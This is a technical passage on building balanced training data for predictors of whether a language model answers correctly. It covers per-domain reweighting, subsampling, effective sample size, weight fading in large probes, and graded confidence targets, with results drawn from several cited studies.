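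Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, explain that balancing only classes or only groups isn't enough because neither makes the label independent of the group. In one experiment, they altered words such as "the" and "my" in Amazon reviews so that the changes correlated with whether readers had found the review helpful, then trained models to predict helpfulness. On test reviews without that correlation, a class-balanced model had an accuracy of 55.8% overall and 9.2% on its worst group. A model trained with joint balancing, which uses the same weights as Makar and colleagues, reached 58.3% and 39.9%.

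### When the question does not reveal its domain

So far the predictor could tell the domain from x. If it can't, it has to average over the domains that x might have come from:

learned odds = Σ w₁(d) × P(d, correct | x) / Σ w₀(d) × P(d, incorrect | x)

Both sums run over the domains, and w₁(d) and w₀(d) are the weights in domain d. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar rule for classifiers whose groups are hidden. The rule divides the probability of each combination of label and group by its frequency in training, adds up these results for each label, and chooses the label with the largest total.

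Suppose a question has an 80% chance of coming from the domain with a 90% correct-answer rate and a 20% chance of coming from the domain with a 10% rate, and contains no other useful clue. Ordinary training leads to a prediction of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. Per-domain label balancing leads to 50% for any mixture of the two domains, so neither weak nor strong hints about the domain change the prediction.

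Balancing domain sizes changes the prediction for ambiguous questions. Suppose a question is equally typical of two domains, one where the model answers 90% of questions correctly and one where it answers 10% correctly. If the first domain has ten times as many examples, ordinary training teaches the predictor to give the question an 83% chance of being answered correctly. With equal domain sizes, the predictor learns to give it 50%. Balancing domain sizes doesn't help with questions whose domain is obvious.

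Per-domain balancing has a drawback when domains overlap. Suppose two datasets both contain easy and hard questions, and in each dataset the language model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Dataset A is three-quarters easy questions, so the model's base accuracy is 70% there. Dataset B is one-quarter easy questions, so its base accuracy is 30%. Ordinary training teaches the predictor to assign a 90% chance of a correct answer to every easy question and a 10% chance to every hard one, which is exactly right in both datasets.

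Per-domain label balancing moves the base accuracy from 70% in A and 30% in B to 50% in both. A predictor that recognises the dataset then gives easy questions 79% in A and 95% in B, although they should get the same score. The distortion is milder if the predictor can see only the question type, in which case it gives easy questions 86% and hard ones 14% in both datasets. Balancing introduced a dependence on the domain without removing any shortcut, because the datasets differed in accuracy only through the questions they contained, and the predictor could already see that difference.

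Real pools probably mix this situation with the harmful one. SimpleQA is hard for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct largely because its questions are about obscure facts, and a predictor may be able to detect obscurity in any dataset. Other differences, such as how strictly a benchmark's graders mark answers, may not be detectable from the question, so a predictor can learn them only by identifying the benchmark.

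### Does cancelling the term waste information?

Cancelling the base-accuracy term discards useful information when the domains and their accuracies stay the same. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) compares this information to the prevalence of a disease, which a doctor needs to interpret a positive test. In the 90/50/10 example, removing the term raises the lookup's Brier score from 0.143 to 0.25.

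Sun and colleagues reply that one can remove the information during training and restore it afterwards. They train a classifier to predict the label and the group together, divide its output by the frequency of each combination in training, and multiply by its frequency where they intend to use the classifier, which they estimate from unlabelled examples. They tested this on chest X-rays and coloured digits, varying the association between label and group in the test data. The unadjusted classifier got worse as the association moved away from the one in training, while classifiers trained to ignore the group performed about equally well throughout. The adjusted classifiers beat the ones trained to ignore the group, especially when the association was strong.

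The same approach suits a self-knowledge predictor because base accuracy is a single number per domain. After per-domain balancing, prior correction adds log[b / (1 − b)] back to the log-odds for any domain whose accuracy the developer knows. In the example with datasets A and B, this returns the prediction for every easy question to exactly 90% if the predictor recognises the dataset. When the language model improves on one domain, the developer can update that domain's base accuracy without retraining the predictor, provided the question term hasn't changed too. Elkan likewise states that the correction is exact only if the mix of examples within each class stays the same when the base rate changes.

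Instead of balancing, a developer could train on the original pool and subtract the base-accuracy term afterwards. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes this kind of subtraction for image classifiers and notes that it relies on the original classifier being calibrated. For self-knowledge predictors, a further problem is that the developer can subtract the term only for domains in the training data. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the predictor may apply a similar domain's accuracy, as in the AIME example, and the developer doesn't know how much to subtract.

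A third option is to handle the term during training. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) adds the logarithm of each label's frequency within the group to the classifier's outputs during training, then leaves it out when the classifier is used. For a self-knowledge predictor, the developer would add log[b / (1 − b)] to its log-odds on every training example from that domain. Since this addition accounts for the domain's accuracy, the predictor only has to learn the question term. Liu and colleagues use a similar correction with estimated groups. When x reveals the domain, the ideal result is the same as under per-domain weighting, but every example keeps a weight of 1, so no rare answer counts five times as much as another. The supporting experiments are on image and text classifiers, and how well the method works for self-knowledge predictors remains to be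 tested.

### What the derivation assumes

Unlimited data is the least realistic assumption. In the earlier SimpleQA example, each of Olmo's 19 correct answers would get a weight of 26 and each incorrect answer a weight of 0.51, so anything those 19 share by chance would strongly influence the predictor. Makar and colleagues note that, given enough data, reweighting alone removes the dependence on a shortcut, but its results are highly variable. They add a penalty that pushes the classifier's internal representations of the two groups to be similar.

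When a predictor isn't flexible enough to fit the true log-odds, weights do more than shift its log-odds. They also change which errors the predictor makes, and therefore how it ranks questions within a domain. Even domain-size or global label balancing can then raise or lower an AUROC. King and Zeng describe a similar effect in logistic regression, where weighting the data can work better than correcting the intercept afterwards if the model has the wrong form and the sample is large. At the other extreme, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the weights may end up having little effect on a network flexible enough to separate its training examples perfectly.

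The question term can also depend on the domain. A long trivia question may be easier than a short one because it contains more clues, while a long maths problem may be harder because it needs more steps. Per-domain balancing leaves both patterns in place, so a predictor still benefits from recognising the domain, because length relates to difficulty differently in each. Schrouff and colleagues tested an extreme case using images of digits with a patch whose colour depended on the digit and the group together. Joint balancing made the label independent of the group, yet the classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 0%. When the colour depended on the group alone, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%.

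Even if all these assumptions hold, the question term applies only to the domains in the training data. A predictor trained on balanced trivia and maths learns which features separate easy questions from hard ones in those two subjects. The same features may not work on a law exam, because the algebra doesn't limit how much the question term can differ between domains.

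## Building the balanced set step by step

Balancing labels within each domain requires counting the model's correct and incorrect answers in that domain. For these counts to be useful, a developer should first settle the domains, then split the questions into training and test sets, then count the answers, and only then discard or reweight any questions.

### Domains, split, counts and caps

A developer should fix the list of domains before seeing any predictor's results, because otherwise they could keep redrawing the boundaries until a favoured method wins. A good domain is one that a predictor could recognise from its input and that has enough correct and wrong answers to balance. MMLU's subjects often have too few wrong answers. With about 27 training questions per subject and an average accuracy of 79% for Qwen3-8B, a typical subject has five or six.

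Merging subjects fixes the shortage, but a predictor can still learn any difference in accuracy between the parts of a merged domain. It gains little by telling apart subjects at 78% and 82%, but balancing subjects at 60% and 98% as a single unit leaves most of the shortcut in place. Merging is therefore safest among subjects with similar base accuracies. However, an accuracy measured on 27 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, so subjects with similar measured accuracies may still differ.

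The developer then removes any held-out domains from the pool entirely and divides the questions in each remaining domain into training, validation and test sets, keeping all attempts at one question together. Resampling comes after the split, because otherwise copies of the same answer can end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose a domain has 970 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and the developer copies each wrong answer 32 times to balance the two groups, then splits the result 80/20 at random. Each wrong answer has a 99.9% chance of appearing in both sets, so a probe can do well on the test set by memorizing the wrong answers.

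In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied the activations from single tokens in a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer directly. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a probe to predict whether the copy would produce the right answer. They assigned whole questions to five folds, then discarded failures within each fold until half the remaining examples were successes, so any combination of folds was also balanced. They scored every probe on unseen questions with the natural proportions of successes and failures. The probes predict the outcome of an altered run, which isn't quite self-knowledge, but the procedure would work unchanged for a self-knowledge predictor.

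A developer should also count questions as well as examples, because examples from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. In their data, LLaMA 3.1 8B supplied 1.77 million examples from only 9,120 questions. A probe learns much less from a thousand wrong answers to 20 questions than from a thousand wrong answers to a thousand questions. The counts should cover only the training questions, so that no information about the test set enters the weights.

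Large domains usually need a cap, or most of what the probe learns about easy and hard questions will come from the biggest dataset. Zhang and colleagues limited each training set to 1,000 problems and report that this didn't affect performance in a pilot experiment. In a lopsided domain, however, a random cut can leave too few examples of the rarer answer type. If the model gets 97% of 20,000 questions right, a random 1,000 of them contain about 30 of the 600 wrong answers. It is therefore better to count the correct and wrong answers before capping, since choosing 500 of each gives a balanced set of the same size.

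### What 30 wrong answers are worth

In a domain with 1,000 training questions and a base accuracy of 97%, subsampling keeps the 30 wrong answers and a random 30 of the correct ones, and discards the other 940. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 questions and gives each wrong answer a weight of 16.7 and each correct answer 0.515.

Keeping 1,000 examples this way isn't the same as having 1,000 useful ones. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size measures the difference:

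effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average, if all examples are independent and equally noisy. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,590, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 8,590, or about 116. When the weights give equal total weight to C correct and I incorrect answers, the formula simplifies to 4 × C × I / (C + I).

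| Base accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | Examples left by subsampling | Weight on each wrong answer | Effective sample size with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 300 | 600 | 1.7 | 840 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 | 5 | 360 |
| 97% | 30 | 60 | 16.7 | 116 |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 |

By this measure, reweighting is never more than twice as good as subsampling. However many correct answers the developer adds, the effective sample size cannot exceed four times the number of wrong answers, which is 120 here, and subsampling keeps twice the number of wrong answers, which is 60. Keeping the 940 discarded answers and reweighting would have increased the effective sample size by about 56 balanced examples.

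Combining the two methods gets most of the benefit with fewer examples. If the developer keeps 120 correct answers alongside the 30 wrong ones and reweights those 150 examples, the effective sample size is 96. Keeping fewer examples can save a lot of storage when each one is a vector of several thousand activations.

### Oversampling and adding questions

Oversampling copies examples with the rarer label until the two labels are equally common. In the 97% domain it produces 1,940 examples, but these still include only 30 different wrong answers, and the effective sample size stays at 116. Oversampling has the same effect on the average loss as weighting.

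Many training programs do the same thing by drawing examples at random, with probabilities that make each batch balanced on average. Idrissi and colleagues reweighted this way and note that it resembles subsampling when training is short, because the model sees each rare example many times before it has seen all the common ones. Their best model on the celebrity photographs, with classes and attributes both balanced, stopped after three passes and by then had seen about 44% of the majority examples. In the 97% domain, a thousand balanced draws would include about 390 of the 970 correct answers.

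Getting new wrong answers requires new questions. More questions from the same source are the safest addition, but at 97% accuracy a developer would need about 33,000 of them to collect 1,000 errors. Harder questions produce errors faster. If the model gets 20% of them right, adding about 1,570 brings the domain to 50%.

The new questions probably look different from the old ones. They may be longer, or come from another exam board. A lookup that recognised only whether a question was old or new would have an AUROC of 0.87 inside this supposedly balanced domain, so the predictor could still use a shortcut, now within the domain instead of between domains. The developer should treat the additions as a separate domain and balance each part, which leaves the original questions with 30 wrong answers again. The additions can stay in the same domain if they differ from the old questions only in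 difficulty, such as arithmetic problems with larger numbers, because the predictor should learn to recognise harder problems.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to a domain the model finds very hard. Adding easier questions to SimpleQA would supply correct answers, but a probe might learn only to tell the added questions from the original ones.

### Partial balancing and domains with few errors

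A developer who finds a weight of 16.7 too large can balance the domain partially, for example by raising the ratio between the two balanced weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. This leaves a fraction 1 − λ of the domain's base-accuracy term in the log-odds. With λ = 0.5, the 97% domain has a weighted accuracy of 85%, compared with 50% under full balancing. Each wrong answer counts 5.7 times as much as a correct one instead of 32 times, and the effective sample size rises from 116 to 671, although the data still contain only 30 errors.

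Half-balancing achieves that stability but leaves much of the domain information in the data. Suppose the pool also contains an equally large domain where the model gets 3% right. A lookup that uses only the domain has a pooled AUROC of 0.97 before balancing, 0.85 after half-balancing and 0.5 after full balancing. Partial balancing suits a developer who expects users to send much the same mixture of questions as the training pool, and so wants to keep some of the domain information.

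A better way to limit the influence of rare answers is to lower the domain's total weight, which still removes the shortcut completely. Per-domain label balancing doesn't require every domain to have the same total. In the 97% domain, the developer could give each wrong answer a weight of 5 and each correct answer 0.155, so that each label adds up to about 150. The domain then counts for 300 instead of 1,000. If the pool also has two domains of 1,000 questions at 50% accuracy, the pool's effective sample size rises from 850 to about 1,910. Subsampling lowers the domain's weight automatically, because it keeps only 60 of the domain's examples.

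The lower weight reduces the domain's influence on what the probe learns about easy and hard questions, which seems fair for a domain with only 30 examples of failure.

Some domains have too few errors to be worth balancing. If a domain has three errors in 1,000 questions, balancing gives those three answers half of the domain's influence on training. Grading mistakes are also a serious problem at high accuracy. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers creates about 10 false errors per 1,000 questions, which would be a third of the 30 recorded errors in the 97% domain. Reading those 30 by hand would take an hour or two and would probably help more than any choice of weights.

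Dropping such domains from training removes the questions at both extremes of accuracy. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, SimpleQA at 2% and GSM8K at 93% would be dropped before TriviaQA and AIME. The predictor would then never train on a dataset where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so the developer should keep the dropped domains for testing. Alternatively, the developer can keep them in training and add each domain's base-accuracy term to the predictor's log-odds, which avoids large weights.

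### Why weights can fade in a large probe

So far, reweighting looks slightly better because it uses more of the data. But it can stop working during training, and probes have the properties that make this likely.

A model with the Llama 8B architecture has 4,096 activations at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer has 4,097 adjustable numbers, including the constant. Suppose the probe trains on 7,000 examples, close to the 7,379 that Zhang and colleagues collected from GSM8K for a model of this size. In 1965, Thomas Cover published a formula for the share of all possible ways of labelling n points that a flat boundary can separate perfectly, assuming the points have no special alignment. If the boundary has d adjustable numbers, the share equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

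For this probe, that means at most 4,096 heads in 6,999 tosses. The expected number is about 3,500, with a standard deviation of 42, so the probability is almost exactly 1. The probe could perfectly separate "correct" from "incorrect" even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. The share of random labelings it can separate falls to a half at 8,194 examples, twice the number of adjustable values, and to almost zero at 9,000. Real correctness labels are easier to separate than random ones because the activations partly predict them, so the problem can persist with even more examples.

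Perfect separation changes what the loss rewards. Let m be an example's margin, meaning its log-odds in favour of the right label. Once m is large, the log loss on that example is close to e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 32 therefore has the same effect as moving the example about 3.5 units closer to the boundary, which is a large shift if typical margins are around 2. But when the data are separable, the probe can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its coefficients, so the margins keep growing and a fixed shift of 3.5 matters less and less.

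As training continues, gradient descent approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two labels. This boundary depends only on the closest examples, so it is the same for any set of positive weights. Earlier work proved this for linear classifiers, and Byrd and Lipton tested whether ordinary neural networks behave similarly. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to how often a network predicted "dog". Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%.

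*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect. The effect can take a long time to appear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weightings needed more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers usually stop such training after three or four.

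Fading weights are a problem if the widest-gap boundary depends on the domain, and there is reason to expect that it does. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that very flexible models tend to choose solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible. In the 97% domain, such a model would predict "correct" for everything except the 30 exceptions, which it would memorise. This would fit the training data perfectly but be useless for spotting new errors.

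One of their experiments closely resembles a probe. They trained a logistic regression, without a penalty on large coefficients, on features from a fixed image network to tell water birds from land birds. The background usually matched the bird, so they weighted the examples to give all four combinations of bird and background equal influence. As they varied the number of features from 1 to 10,000, the error rate on the worst combination was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 features. It was at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit the training data perfectly, even though their average error improved. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, this harm from larger models disappeared when the groups in the data were equal in size.

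### Subsampling against reweighting

Subsampling avoids this problem by changing which examples the probe has to separate. It leaves fewer examples, which makes perfect separation easier, but the probe can no longer get most of a domain right by always predicting "correct". It would have to memorise the other half of the domain. Sagawa and colleagues found that a very large model trained on a subsample of less than 5% of the data performed about as well, both on average and on the worst group, as a small model trained on all of the data with weights.

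Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling and reweighting by combination of class and attribute, and found that reweighting depended much more on regularisation, meaning any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. With careful tuning, the two methods were almost equal, with average worst-group accuracies of 78.8% for subsampling and 78.4% for reweighting. With only weak regularisation and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points and reweighting lost 12. Subsampling was also much faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass against 33 for reweighting.

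Subsampling by class alone, which corresponds to global label balancing, scored 69.6%, about four points below no balancing. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding examples at random may remove most of a very small group. Likewise, if a developer keeps a random quarter of all correct answers in a language model answer pool, only about five of Olmo's 19 on SimpleQA would remain.

Later work partly restores the case for reweighting. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reconciles the findings that weights help early in training but have no effect on where very long training ends up. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining a network's last layer on fixed features, which is mathematically almost the same as training a linear probe. It found that weights still help when there are few examples relative to dimensions, but that the best weights depend on more than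 label proportions. They also depend on how many dimensions the features really use, which in large models is often far fewer than the nominal number. A 4,096-dimensional probe may therefore behave like a smaller one, and the effect of its weights may be less likely to fade than Cover's result suggests.

These experiments mostly concern images, and none balances a pool of language model answers. For probes, reweighting seems safe if the probe is trained with a substantial penalty on large coefficients (an L2 penalty, also called weight decay) or stops training early, and if the developer checks that the weights have had an effect. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. They also note that the strength of the weighting then depends on the strength of the penalty.

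To check whether the weights are working, the developer can train the probe with and without them and compare the average log-odds in each domain on validation questions. In the 97% domain, balanced weights should lower the log-odds by about 3.5. If the two probes give nearly the same scores, the weights have lost most of their effect, and the developer can strengthen the penalty, shorten training, reduce the number of dimensions, or switch to subsampling. Subsampling discards data, but the developer can recover some of it by training several probes on different random subsets of the common label and averaging their scores, though all the probes will share the same few rare answers.

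| Method | What happens to 970 correct and 30 wrong answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | 30 of each remain | Discards 940 correct answers |
| Reweighting | All remain, with a weight ratio of 32 to 1 | Weights can fade in a large probe |
| Oversampling | About 32 copies of each wrong answer | Same as reweighting, plus leaks if done before the split |
| Adding harder questions | New wrong answers join the domain | The probe learns to recognise the new source |

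### What developers have done in practice

Wolf and colleagues used probes to predict a task's difficulty, not whether a single answer was correct. They subsampled the maths and code tasks but reweighted the software tasks. In maths and code, a task counted as positive if the target model solved it in one to three of eight attempts. Subsampling left 2,340 maths tasks of each label for the smaller target model and 1,313 for the larger one.

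For software tasks, the model made up to three attempts, and a task was positive if some attempts succeeded and others failed. There were 362 positives among 1,757 tasks, so subsampling to balance the classes would have left 724 tasks. Using the full set with balanced weights gives a considerably larger effective sample size of about 1,150. The researchers tried both methods for software while searching for the best settings, but they report results only for the weighted loss, so their work doesn't show which was better.

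Zhang and colleagues also kept all their examples, and they used the two safeguards that theory recommends, weight decay and early stopping. Their results contain a warning about tuning, however. They chose α, the tuning factor in their loss, by searching over eight values from 0.3 to 3. Multiplying α by the weight that balances the labels gives the weight that each probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B really used:

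| Dataset | Share of correct answers in training | Weight that would balance the labels | Chosen α | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71% | 0.41 | 3.0 | 1.23 |
| MATH | 77% | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| AIME | 35% | 1.84 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 44% | 1.26 | 0.7 | 0.88 |

A weight of 1 means no balancing. In every case, tuning moved the weight back towards 1 or past it, largely undoing the balancing. This probably happened because Zhang and colleagues ranked the candidates by validation accuracy, which rewards a probe for leaning towards the more common label. It did little harm in their study, where each probe covered a single dataset. On a pool of datasets, choosing a separate α for each domain this way would bring back the domain shortcut.

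In *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2022) varied the share of correct answers while training a separate model to predict whether an image classifier's answer was correct. At every second training step, they made a trial update on one batch, then tested the updated predictor on another batch with a randomly chosen share of correct answers, between 0% and 100%. The real update used the losses from both batches, so it favoured changes that also worked under different proportions. On the remaining steps, the test batch contained a different kind of image.

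The study is relevant here because it compared its method with ordinary reweighting and resampling, although its predictions concerned images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the classifier labeled with more than 99% accuracy, the AUROC was 0.988 without balancing, 0.981 with reweighting and 0.983 with resampling. Reweighting also lowered the predictor's score for picking out errors from 45.9 to 31.7, where higher is better. The version of the new method that varied only the proportions scored 46.7. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that the classifier labeled with more than 93% accuracy, all the AUROCs were between 0.921 and 0.923.

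Large weights on a handful of errors probably caused the loss on MNIST. The lack of improvement on CIFAR-10 matches the algebra for a single dataset, where balancing only shifts the log-odds by a constant. Two recent studies of ordinary classifiers support this. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting a logistic regression moved its constant term and hardly changed the other coefficients. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification*, prove that with enough data and a flexible enough predictor, weighted and unweighted training perform identically apart from a shift in the decision threshold. In more complex simulations, they also found cases where weighting helped predictors of limited complexity.

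To apply Qu and colleagues' method to pooled datasets, a developer would draw a separate random share of correct answers for each domain, so that no domain had a stable base accuracy. The trial update is essential because random shares alone would average out to 50%. That would be the same as balancing labels within each domain, but with noisier batches.

### Validation, testing and records

Validation questions, like test questions, keep their natural proportions. The measure used to choose settings shouldn't reward knowing the domain. Within-domain AUROC averaged over domains is one such measure. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose their L2 penalty by AUROC on questions used neither to fit the probe nor for its final test. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, subsampling by combination of class and attribute lost 10.4 points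 and reweighting lost 17.2.

The proportion of positive examples in the evaluation data can also distort comparisons between probes. Wolf and colleagues report calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.09 for their maths and code probes, which they appear to have evaluated on balanced data, and 0.294 for the software probe. Only 20.6% of the software tasks were positive, so a probe that gave every task a score of 50% would also have a calibration error of 0.294. The gap between the domains is probably due more to these proportions than to the quality of the probes.

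Finally, the developer should save a record for every domain, including those that needed no balancing. For the 97% domain with its reduced total weight, it would contain:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Training questions, correct and incorrect | 970 and 30 |
| Natural base accuracy | 97% |
| Method | Reweighting |
| Weight per correct and per incorrect answer | 0.155 and 5 |
| Share of correct answers after weighting | 50% |
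| Total weight of the domain | 300 |
| Effective sample size | 116 |

The record should also include the random seed for the split and any subsampling, and the number of questions the developer removed by capping. Prior correction requires the natural base accuracy and the weights, which a subsampled file no longer contains. For example, thirty correct and thirty incorrect answers could have come from a domain where the model's accuracy was 97%, 50% or 3%.

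## Balancing when the targets are graded

The methods so far count correct and incorrect answers. Some self-knowledge predictors learn from a number between 0 and 1 instead, such as 0.7 for a question that the language model got right in 7 of 10 attempts. Others are language models that learn to write a confidence like "70%" after their answer. These graded targets don't form two classes that can be equalised, but a predictor can still use the domain shortcut, lowering its loss by giving every question its domain's average target.

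### How developers make graded targets

The simplest graded target is the share of sampled answers that are correct. Adding one labelled copy of the question for each of 30 sampled answers, the 2022 practice, has the same effect on the log loss as training on that share.

A target estimated from few samples is noisy. If the model's true chance of answering correctly is p, the share of correct answers among n samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5 that is 0.16 with 10 samples, 0.09 with 30 and 0.05 with 100. A question that the model gets right half the time will score 7 or more out of 10 about 17% of the time. This noise doesn't bias the predictor, because the share equals p on average, but it causes problems when a developer sorts questions by their targets.

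More accurate targets don't always train better predictors. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on its own TriviaQA answers and varied only the source of the confidence written after each one. They then tested the models on three other sets of factual questions:

| Source of the target | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the question's 20 sampled answers that were right | 0.227 | 0.747 |
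| Share of the 20 that gave the same answer | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| A probe's score for the answer | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| The probe's average score over the question's answers | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The share of right answers was a closer estimate of the model's accuracy on each training question than the probe's score, yet training on it led to twice the calibration error. Sampling noise doesn't seem to be the main reason, because most of the extra error came from questions the model almost never gets right, where noise is small. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they reflect only what the model's activations contain.

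### One target for a whole subtask

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions. They divided the questions into subtasks by operation, number of digits and number format. They sampled 100 questions from each subtask and gave them all the same target, GPT-3's accuracy on that subtask. They acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence this way, because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

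When every question's target is the model's accuracy on its subtask, the predictor learns to output that accuracy. Suppose the model correctly answers 90% of the easiest tenth of a subtask's questions and about 12% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 20%. A predictor that outputs 20% for every question matches every target, so its loss is zero. A predictor that outputs 90% for the easy questions and 12% for the others has a mean squared error of 0.054 against the targets, but its Brier score against the real outcomes is 0.106, compared with 0.16 for the constant 20%. Training therefore favours the worse predictor. Balancing within the subtask can't help, because all its targets are identical.

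How much this matters depends on the size of the subtasks. Three-digit subtraction is a narrow category, so its accuracy gives information about difficulty that might carry over to other questions with long numbers. If a developer treated all of TriviaQA as one subtask, the targets would only teach the predictor to recognize the dataset and look up its average accuracy.

Lin and colleagues trained a model on addition and subtraction and tested it on other arithmetic. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same questions with a separate true-or-false label for each answer. The constant in the table is the single probability that worked best on the training questions.

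| Training target | Brier score, questions with several right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask accuracy | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Each answer's own label | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Each target gave the better result on one test and did about as well as the constant on the other. The comparison is confounded because the second model expressed its confidence as the probability of the word "True" instead of writing a number. Overfitting was also harder to prevent in the second model, because early stopping was available only for the model with subtask targets.

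### Evening out consistency scores

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled 10 answers per question and calculated a consistency score, the share of answers that matched the most common one. Each question's target was the model's accuracy on all questions in the dataset with the same score, plus random noise of up to 0.05 either way. On MMLU-PRO, a harder version of MMLU, a score of 8 out of 10 might give a target of 0.35.

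These targets vary within a dataset, but they also depend on the dataset. GPT-4.1-mini's consistency scores differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.29 on MMLU-PRO and 0.08 on TriviaQA, so the same score leads to different targets in the two datasets.

Perfect consistency was by far the most common score, so the researchers discarded questions with that score until it was at most 20% more frequent than the second most common. This reduced the imbalance without making the distribution uniform. It also lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy among the remaining questions from 54% to 31% on MMLU-PRO, from 46% to 23% on GSM8K and from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA.

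The trimming did not reduce the domain shortcut. The combined training set had 2,000 questions each from MMLU-PRO and GSM8K and 800 from TriviaQA. Given the accuracies above, a predictor that only looks up each dataset's accuracy has a pooled AUROC of 0.62 on that mixture both before and after trimming.

Steyvers and colleagues report AUROC separately for each dataset, so the lookup can't inflate their results. For GPT-4.1-mini, they were:

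| Test dataset | AUROC before | Trained on this dataset | Trained on all three | Calibration error before | Trained on this dataset | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | – | 0.73 | 0.10 | – | 0.18 |
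| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | – | 0.75 | 0.23 | – | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | – | 0.63 | 0.33 | – | 0.20 |

Pooling the three datasets barely reduced performance on any of them. Training on a single dataset transferred unevenly to the other two. Training only on GSM8K lowered AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.75 to 0.71, while training only on MMLU-PRO raised it slightly, to 0.78. On the last three datasets, the study tested only the model trained on the pooled data, so it doesn't show whether pooling helped there.

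The drop in calibration error on the training datasets looks larger than it would be in use, because the researchers trimmed the test questions too. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1-mini reported roughly 90% confidence almost regardless of the question. It answered 49% of the trimmed TriviaQA questions correctly, so its calibration error was 0.41. On the full dataset, where its most common answer was right 84% of the time, the same confidence would have given an error of only about 0.06.

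The reverse happened on TruthfulQA. The model answered 81% of those questions correctly, so its habitual 90% confidence was nearly right by luck. The combined training targets averaged about 32%, which probably pushed its confidence too low for an easier dataset. But trimming may not be the only cause. Trimming changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B much less, yet that model's calibration error on TruthfulQA still rose from 0.08 to 0.18, while its AUROC barely changed (0.66 to 0.67).

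Training a model without the trimming could have settled this, but the researchers never did so. They did test removing the other two design choices. Using raw consistency scores as targets left AUROC about the same but raised calibration error on MMLU-PRO from 0.05 to 0.31. Removing the noise changed neither measure much, though the model then used only 12 distinct confidence values on TriviaQA instead of 81.

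Their second kind of training needs no balancing across domains. They showed the model two questions from the same dataset and trained it to pick the one with the higher consistency score, so recognising the dataset doesn't help. On its own, this training didn't improve the model's stated confidence on single questions. Combined with the graded targets, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's average AUROC on the three held-out datasets by 0.03 and lowered calibration error by 0.04, compared with graded targets alone. Some of that gain may come from having more training examples.

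### A flat spread of targets

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) directly tested balancing graded targets in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled 50 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 36,915 maths problems. Each answer's target was the average of the model's success rate on that problem and the answer's own result, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solved a problem in 45 of 50 attempts, its right answers got a target of 0.95 and its wrong answers got 0.45.

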